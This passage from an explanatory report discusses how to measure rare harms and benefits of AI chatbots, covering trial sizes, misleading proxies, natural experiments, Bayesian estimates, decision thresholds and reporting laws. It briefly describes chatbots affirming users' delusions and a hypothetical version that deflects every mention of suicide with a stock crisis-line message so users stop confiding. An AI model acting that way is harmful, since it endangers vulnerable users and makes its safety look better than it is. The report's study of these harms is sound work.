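*n* = 7.85 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million person-years

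Each group would need 4.3 million people for a year, with about 430 deaths in one group and 516 in the other. A company with 900 million users has enough people, but it would have to find out which of them had died.

A proxy outcome is a more common event used in place of a rare one. Suppose 0.15% of users have a conversation about suicide each week, and a new version reduces that by 10%, to 0.135%:

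*n* = 7.85 × 0.00285 / 0.00015² ≈ 1 million users

Each group would now need about a million people for a single week. Releasing the new version to 1% of 900 million users would provide 9 million.

Classifier errors can raise this number a lot. If 39% of flagged conversations are genuine, as in the earlier example of a rare condition, a 10% fall in genuine cases reduces the number of flags by only 3.9%. Each group would then need nearly 7 million users.

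Studying people at higher risk would also make a trial smaller, but it would mean experimenting on the people most vulnerable to harm. If people who discuss suicide with a chatbot have a death rate of about 0.4% a year, detecting the same 20% increase would take about 110,000 person-years in each group instead of 4.3 million.

### When the proxy misleads

A proxy is useful only if changing it also changes the outcome that matters. Suppose 1,500 of every million users discuss suicide with the old version of an AI system each week. A new version answers every mention of suicide with the same crisis-line message, so 300 of those people stop confiding in it. The number of users who discuss suicide with the system falls by 20%, but nobody is safer, and some of the 300 may have nowhere else to talk about it.

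Conversely, if a better version makes people feel able to talk, 300 more may mention suicidal thoughts they would have kept to themselves. The count then rises by 20%, although talking may be helping them.

Measuring the share of bad replies doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the old version gives 300 bad replies in 1,500 crisis conversations, or 20%. A new version drives away the 500 most distressed users, whose conversations would have produced 200 of the bad replies. That leaves 100 bad replies in 1,000 conversations, or 10%, even though the chatbot treats the remaining users exactly as before.

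Researchers should include everyone they assigned to each version in the analysis, even people who stopped using it. They should also measure outcomes outside the chatbot, for example by sending both groups the same survey about suicidal thoughts or checking hospital records.

How people feel right after a conversation is a poor proxy for their long-term health. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models improved people's mood more in the moment, but the people who used them had no better emotional health after four weeks. Participants also found the warmer models more engaging at first, but that advantage had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people would like the warmer models over time.

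A model that recognises a crisis doesn't reliably handle it well. Liao and colleagues rated Grok 4.3 as recognising the user's risk in 85% of conversations, but 83% of its conversations had at least five harmful flags.

### Randomising people at risk

Most researchers accept a randomised trial only if experts don't know which option is better for the participants. A developer therefore can't give half of its suicidal users a version that it believes is more dangerous. It could compare two safeguards that both seem reasonable, such as showing a crisis line immediately or first asking whether the person is safe. If a new service can't yet help everyone, choosing its first users by lottery can also be fair.

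The main objection to such trials inside a product is that users signed up for a chatbot, not research on suicide. Someone in a crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent. But releasing an untested version to everyone also exposes people at risk to unknown effects, and makes those effects harder to detect. A random staged release exposes fewer people at first and can reveal a problem in time to stop the release.

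A reasonable compromise is to ask users for consent when they are well and have an independent ethics committee review the plan. Both groups should have access to crisis help, and someone outside the company should be able to stop the trial. Kirk and colleagues had approval from two ethics bodies, obtained consent and, at the end of the study, gave participants information about relationships with AI. But they studied the general population, and a trial of suicidal users would need much closer supervision.

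Protecting participants can also limit what a trial shows. EAGLES, the trial of stop-smoking drugs, excluded people at high risk of suicidal behaviour, and the related trial of Israeli students excluded those with severe psychiatric disorders. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people most likely to appear in reports of harm. A human team that steps in during a crisis creates a similar problem because it may prevent the events researchers want to count, which is a good reason to keep the team and count its interventions.

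### Updates and retirements as natural experiments

When a company changes a chatbot for its own reasons, researchers can compare how users fare before and after. The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 looks like an ideal case, since users didn't choose the date. They might have done worse afterward if the model had been keeping people alive, or better if it had been reinforcing delusions.

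A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up seasonal changes and news events. Researchers can try to remove these by subtracting the change in a similar group that didn't lose its model, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose these are monthly psychiatric emergency visits per 100,000 people:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o users | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Similar users of another model | 20 | 26 | +6 |

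Subtracting 6 from 12 suggests that the retirement caused 6 extra visits per 100,000. But visits rose by 30% in both groups, so a researcher who compared percentages would find no effect. The method works best when the groups start at similar levels and have followed the same trend for months.

In this case, finding a similar group would be difficult. The few people still using GPT-4o had deliberately chosen an older model. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5 on the same day, so users of those models can't serve as a comparison.

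The retirement date also doesn't cleanly separate the periods before and after the change. OpenAI announced the retirement two weeks in advance, so some people may have become distressed or left before it happened. Others could keep using GPT-4o through the programming interface. OpenAI had also recently introduced age prediction in most markets, which could have changed some users' experience.

Researchers would have to follow people outside ChatGPT, because anyone who left in protest would disappear from its logs. The effect would also have to be large for them to detect it. If 900,000 people used GPT-4o each day and had an average risk of suicide, we would expect about seven suicides a month. A 20% increase would add one or two.

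Even a clear rise in distress would be hard to interpret. As with Replika's removal of erotic role-play, the model might have been protecting people, or losing it might have hurt them. The #keep4o campaign could also have added to the distress. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether the distress faded.

A gradual update, such as switching on memory for different accounts in different weeks, usually makes a better natural experiment than one released to everyone at once, provided the order in which accounts receive it is unrelated to how people use the chatbot.

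The method is weaker when people choose the change themselves. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used matching and difference-in-differences to study Reddit posts by users of AI companions. The posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about relationships with other people. Matching can make users look similar to the comparison group before they start, but it can't rule out that someone turned to a companion because their life was about to get worse.

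### Combining the evidence in one calculation

None of these methods is likely to settle a question about a rare effect by itself. Bayes' rule can combine their results, using the same kind of likelihood ratio that measures the weight of a single report.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom about 25,000 would have a first episode of psychosis each year even without using it. Its developer considers three possibilities: the chatbot causes no extra episodes, 100 a year, or 1,000 a year. Before looking at the evidence, the developer gives these possibilities probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. These probabilities are a judgement, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

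The developer has received 80 reports in a year. That number is realistic because about 83 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned a suspected new mental illness. Staff merge duplicates and keep only cases where a log shows that chatbot use came before the symptoms, which leaves 20.

Some of these 20 people would have become ill anyway. The developer doesn't know how many such mistaken reports to expect in a year, but considers 5, 10 and 20 equally likely. It also assumes that 1% of the episodes the chatbot causes lead to a report that passes the checks. If the chatbot causes 1,000 episodes, we would therefore expect 10 reports on top of the mistaken ones. The standard formula for counts of rare events, the Poisson distribution, gives the chance of receiving exactly 20:

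| Mistaken reports expected | If the chatbot causes none | If it causes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 0 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Average | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The likelihood ratio is 4.8 / 3.0, or about 1.6, so the reports only slightly favour the large effect. If the developer had been certain that 10 of the reports would be mistaken, the ratio would have been about 48, but most of that apparent strength would have come from ignoring the uncertainty in that number.

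In the log study, researchers use hospital records to find people who became psychotic, then compare their AI conversations with those of similar users. The people who became psychotic had 1.5 times the odds of having received replies that affirmed a delusion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0). If 10% of similar users receive such replies, and the AI causes episodes only in people who receive them, the odds ratio would be 1.4 for 1,000 caused episodes, 1.04 for 100, and 1 for none.

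The likelihood ratio depends on how far the result is from each prediction on a logarithmic scale:

likelihood ratio = exp[(*d*₀² − *d*₁²) / 2*s*²]

Here *d*₀ is the distance from the "no effect" prediction (0.405), *d*₁ is the distance from the prediction for 1,000 episodes (0.069), and *s* is the uncertainty. Random error alone gives an *s* of 0.15 and a likelihood ratio of about 35. But people who are becoming ill may draw out more affirming replies. If this confounding could plausibly change the odds ratio by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, *s* rises to 0.34 and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.

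The developer randomly gives half its users a version that avoids affirming delusions, and conversations with signs of delusion fall by 10% in that group. The developer judges that this result would be 60% likely if the chatbot causes 1,000 episodes, 45% likely if it causes 100, and 40% likely if it causes none, because the conversations could change without anyone's health changing. The likelihood ratio for 1,000 episodes over none is 1.5. Adding participants would make the 10% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make the conversations a better indicator of illness.

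Multiplying everything together gives:

| | No extra episodes | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Reports | × 1 | × 1.01 | × 1.59 |
| Log study | × 1 | × 1.14 | × 2.03 |
| Trial | × 1 | × 1.13 | × 1.50 |
| Final probability | 48% | 18% | 34% |

The last row divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The chance of the large effect has risen from 10% to 34%, which is enough to take the possibility seriously but far from proof.

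The assumption that 1% of caused episodes are reported is a guess. Here is how the result changes if it is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Caused episodes reported | No extra episodes | 100 | 1,000 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 20% | 24% | 260 episodes |
| 1% | 48% | 18% | 34% | 350 episodes |
| 10% | 63% | 37% | Almost 0 | 37 episodes |

If people report 10% of caused episodes, 1,000 episodes would have produced about 100 reports on top of the mistaken ones. Only 20 arrived, so the large effect is almost impossible, although the smaller one becomes more likely. If people report only 0.1%, even the large effect would add just one report, so the reports are almost uninformative and the result depends on the other two studies. The same 20 reports can support an estimate of 37 episodes or 350, depending on the reporting probability. Collecting better data on that probability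 may be more useful than collecting more reports.

The same method works for claims of benefit, with prevented deaths in place of caused episodes. But the number of mistaken reports would be even harder to estimate, since nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot about feeling suicidal survives, and many of them could sincerely credit the chatbot.

### Why more reports from one source add little

Suppose the developer waits another year and receives 20 more reports through the same form. If 1% of caused episodes are reported, the probability of the large effect falls slightly, from 34% to 29%, despite the additional reports.

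This happens because two explanations fit the reports equally well. The form could attract 20 mistaken reports a year, or 10 mistaken ones and 10 real ones. Both explanations predict 20 reports every year, so collecting more reports can rule out combinations with a different total but can never separate these two.

Now suppose the 20 extra reports come from a different source, such as hospital doctors, with its own unknown number of mistaken reports. If the other assumptions stay the same, the probability of the large effect rises to 44%, because chance and error could explain both sets of reports only if both sources produced unusually many mistaken ones.

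The second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If the doctors asked about chatbots because they had read about the first 20 cases, both sources could share the same mistake. The log study must also find its cases without using the reports. If it had started with the 20 people who sent in reports, multiplying its likelihood ratio by that of the reports would count the same people twice.

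## Deciding what to do and what to publish

A developer that estimates a 34% chance that its chatbot causes 1,000 extra psychotic episodes a year can't put off a decision by asking for more research. If it leaves the chatbot unchanged for another six months, it has decided to do so, and people may fall ill as a result. The developer has to weigh what would be lost by acting on a false alarm against the harm of waiting if the effect is real.

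Let *p* be the probability that the effect is real, *F* the cost of acting if it isn't, and *D* the net harm that acting now would prevent if it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If delay would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the effect is more than 10% likely. The usual 5% significance level doesn't depend on how much harm either mistake would do.

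Suppose the research will take six months. If the chatbot causes 1,000 episodes a year, it will cause 500 in that time. A change that makes it less likely to affirm delusions might prevent half of them, so *D* is 250 episodes. If the change turns out to be unnecessary, the chatbot will have been more argumentative for no benefit, which would mostly annoy people who write fiction or discuss religion. If the developer considers that as bad as 10 episodes, the threshold is 10/260, or about 4%. Even if it is as bad as 100 episodes, the threshold is only 29%, so a 34% chance is enough.

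Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent all 500 episodes, but 100 million people would lose it. If the developer considers an unnecessary withdrawal as bad as 1,000 episodes, the threshold for withdrawing it is 1,000/1,500, or 67%. The same evidence therefore justifies changing the model but not withdrawing it. These comparisons are value judgements, and a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate the harm withdrawal would do. It should write down its figures so that outsiders can challenge them.

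### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | Evidence that usually justifies it | For a possible harm | For a possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | One report with a real person, product and event | Save the conversation, with permission | The same |
| Investigate | Several independent reports, or one with a very unusual log | Look for similar replies and compare what happened to the users | The same, including users who later died |
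| Warn | A plausible effect that people can do something about | Tell users and doctors what to watch for | Tell staff which behaviour the next update might remove |
| Change the model | A probability above the threshold for that change | Remove the behaviour | Protect or extend the behaviour |
| Withdraw | A severe harm that a smaller change can't fix | Take the version offline | Postpone a planned retirement |

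A developer can skip steps on this ladder. If a new version seems dangerous and the previous one still works, a few good reports may be enough to justify going back, because doing so has few downsides. Warnings can also do harm, as when fear of varenicline's side effects deterred smokers from taking a drug that would have helped them quit. Every response should have a review date, because a precaution that nobody revisits can become permanent without better evidence.

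The same calculation applies to claims of benefit. Suppose a developer plans to retire an old model with 900,000 daily users, and 40 of them write that it stopped them from attempting suicide. Nearly everyone who has a suicidal conversation survives, so these reports are weak evidence, and the developer puts the chance that the model prevents suicides at only 10%. At the average suicide rate, about 80 of the 900,000 users would die by suicide each year. The developer estimates that, if the benefit is real, the model prevents eight deaths a year that its replacement would not. Given the 10% chance that it is real, keeping the model would save an expected 0.8 lives a year.

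But replay tests show that the old model affirms delusions more often than its replacement. The developer estimates a 30% chance that this leads to six extra deaths a year, or 1.8 expected deaths a year. On these figures, it should retire the old model, which would save a net one expected life a year.

An abrupt retirement could hurt people who depend on the model, whether or not the model ever prevented a suicide. Suppose retiring it abruptly has a 5% chance of contributing to 20 deaths, or one expected death. A three-month transition that halved this risk would prevent 0.5 expected deaths, while keeping the old model for that long would cause 0.25, so the transition is worth the delay. During the transition, the developer could let users try both models and transfer their saved memories. If it moved accounts in random order, it would also learn whether losing the model harmed people.

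A 10% chance of benefit would not justify advertising the model as a way to prevent suicide, because someone might rely on it instead of calling a crisis line. Protecting a behaviour requires much less evidence than telling people in danger to depend on it.

### What to publish with a claim

Readers can't judge a collection of reports without knowing how its publisher assembled it. A company that publishes 10 rescue stories after receiving 12 has much stronger evidence than one that picked the best 10 from 12,000. The table lists what a developer should publish and applies the list to two claims by other researchers. One is about delusions among people who wrote to the Human Line Project, and the other is about suicide attempts that Replika users said the app had stopped.

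| What to publish | Harm: Human Line Project reports | Benefit: Replika survey |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A support group's form for reporting harm | An emailed survey of people who had used the app for over a month |
| Dates | August 2025 to February 2026 | Late 2021 |
| Case definition | Text consistent with delusions, on which clinicians often disagreed | Inconsistent: an end to suicidal thoughts in one place, to an attempt in another |
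| Number screened and excluded | 237 responses, of which 52 were unusable and 102 were consistent with delusions | 1,006 participants, of whom 30 volunteered the claim |
| Exposure | Unknown, because nobody knows how many users could have written in | Known for participants, but not for people who had left or died |
| Background rate | No comparison group | No comparison with people who didn't use Replika |
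| Checks made | Removal of duplicates and coding by pairs of clinicians | Sorting by theme, with no investigation of the 30 cases |
| Who paid or had an interest | A support group for people harmed by chatbots collected the data | Stanford paid, and the lead author later founded an AI company |

An accurate summary of either claim would give the number of reported cases and say that nobody knows how many of them the chatbot caused or prevented. This would be less striking than "AI psychosis is spreading" or "chatbots prevent suicide", but it would hold up under careful reading.

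A developer should also publish both the harms and the benefits it finds in the same set of conversations. If staff search a million conversations for rescues, they should search the same ones for encouragement of suicide and report both results.

### Which deaths and crises the law covers

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to report individual deaths. It defines a serious incident to include a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to someone's death or serious harm to their health. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This could cover a suicide or a psychotic episode, but only if the company learns of the event and accepts that its model contributed. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody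 has to combine these reports with those sent to national authorities or make them public.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act require monitoring after release and incident reports for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones, some until 2028. The delay would make little difference to general-purpose chatbots, because ordinary conversation is not on the high-risk list. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect.

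The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so sixty suicides in separate conversations would not qualify. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include harm from such a catastrophe and a death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over the model. A case in which a chatbot encourages one person's delusion is unlikely to meet any of these definitions.

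Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A bereaved family could therefore write to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law probably wouldn't cover their case.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and its crisis rules also took effect in January 2026. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and publish their protocol for doing so, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, from 1 July 2027 operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports should therefore include referrals issued in 2026. The state must post data from these reports on its website, according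 to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say that both it and SB 53 cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies.

| Law | Reporting duty in December 2026 | One user's suicide | One user's psychosis | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Yes, if the model contributed | Yes, if the harm is serious and the model contributed | No requirement |
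| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems only | Not for an ordinary chatbot | Not for an ordinary chatbot | No requirement |
| California SB 53 | In force | Almost never | Almost never | No individual reports |
| California SB 243 | Starts July 2027 | Counts crisis referrals, not deaths | Only if the user also expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 2027 | Almost never | Almost never | No requirement |

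Suppose Sophie Rottenberg and the software engineer had both lived in California and used a chatbot covered by SB 243. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Rottenberg, so she would have added at least one referral to the published total, and so would the engineer if it had done the same for her. Readers of that total could not tell that Rottenberg died and that the engineer believes the chatbot saved her. A man who went to hospital believing he was a prophet, but never mentioned suicide, would not add to the total.

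More laws are coming. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

### Monitoring by the FDA

US makers of medical devices already have to report deaths that their products may have caused. That requirement does little to cover chatbots, because companies don't sell general-purpose ones as medical devices. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out research for Congress, confirmed in November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used one for mental health advice in 2025. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* lists potential harm, unproven effectiveness and changing regulation as the main challenges, and includes experts' warnings that some safeguards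 may not work. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but doesn't guarantee approval.

The FDA is considering how to monitor products that do count as devices. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks, among other questions, whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. It stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the possible monitoring methods, including repeated benchmark tests and clinician reviews of a sample of the device's work.

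That exchange makes sense only if the monitoring can detect the harm. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 random conversations every three months and find no dangerous replies. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. A sample that small would help find common mistakes, but it would almost certainly miss a reply that contributes to one death in a million conversations. Reports from patients and families would have to reveal some of the harms that the sample misses.

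The FDA also recognises that a tool can do harm by sending too few or too many people to emergency care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) agrees that regulators should count both errors, and warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful products. This is the same trade-off as in the threshold formula, but the harm from delay now includes harm to people who could have benefited from a product still awaiting approval.

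### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenage users on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average like this gives little information about rare crises.

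OpenAI also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those chats would have ended anyway. If chats end at a constant rate and have seven minutes left on average, about half will end within five minutes without any reminder. OpenAI could measure the real effect by showing the reminder at random times and comparing how soon people stop with and without it.

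On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published a test of the teenage version of ChatGPT. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

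OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts. If alerts had been active on 12 independent accounts, getting no alerts would suggest that they work less than about 22% of the time. If they weren't active yet, the test shows only that new users are unprotected at first, which parents would still want to know. Repeating the test two days after linking the accounts would settle most of this dispute.

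Neither publication shows whether teenagers came to harm. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish how many alerts it sent, how many were mistaken, and what happened afterwards in families that agree to share this.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

Several proposals would require companies to disclose more. A Stanford group's policy summary, Stanford SPIRALS, recommends requiring companies to report safety protocols and test results, and giving outside auditors access. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) treats AI companions as a public health problem. The proposal to adapt the UK's Yellow Card scheme comes closest to a registry of individual cases.

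A useful registry would accept reports from users, relatives and doctors, and use the same form for harms and benefits. When a serious report arrived, the developer would have to preserve the conversation and supply the model version, subject to the user's consent or a legal order. The registry would publish each product's totals next to its number of users, so that readers wouldn't think a product was more dangerous just because more people used it.

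The best argument for making companies take part is that voluntary disclosure puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. When OpenAI published its estimate of how many users discuss suicide, the headlines were about ChatGPT, not about competitors that had published nothing. Requiring every large company to take part would remove that disadvantage and make their figures easier to compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) also favours legal duties over voluntary commitments.

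Cost is a reasonable objection, particularly if every state writes its own rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much, and prefers transparency and targeted safeguards. One national form, with an exemption for small companies, would avoid much of the expense.

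Privacy is a harder problem, because some people would confide less if they knew that a company might pass on what they wrote, even if the registry published only national totals. The duty should therefore begin when someone reports an event, not whenever a classifier flags a conversation.

A registry would also attract many poor reports, a problem drug regulators already face. If there were a billion users and one in 10,000 wrote in each year, the registry would receive 100,000 reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 50,000 hours and require about 30 full-time staff. That is affordable, but following up every report would not be. Staff would have to prioritize deaths, hospital admissions and cases with a log, and treat the rest as leads.

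The most serious objection to publishing counts is that companies might stop looking for crises. Suppose two companies' chatbots are each involved in 500 crises a year. One company searches carefully and finds 400, while the other barely searches and finds 25. If both publish their counts, the careful company appears 16 times as dangerous. California's count of crisis referrals has this weakness, because a chatbot that fails to recognise suicidal users will issue fewer referrals and may look safer.

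Regulators can reduce the incentive not to look for cases by setting a minimum amount of searching, for example by having outside clinicians read a random sample of the same size from every large company. They could also fine companies for hiding cases or failing to search, but not simply for reporting a high number. A reporting duty limited to deaths and other serious events seems worthwhile if it comes with those protections, but otherwise it could leave the public with less information than it has now.
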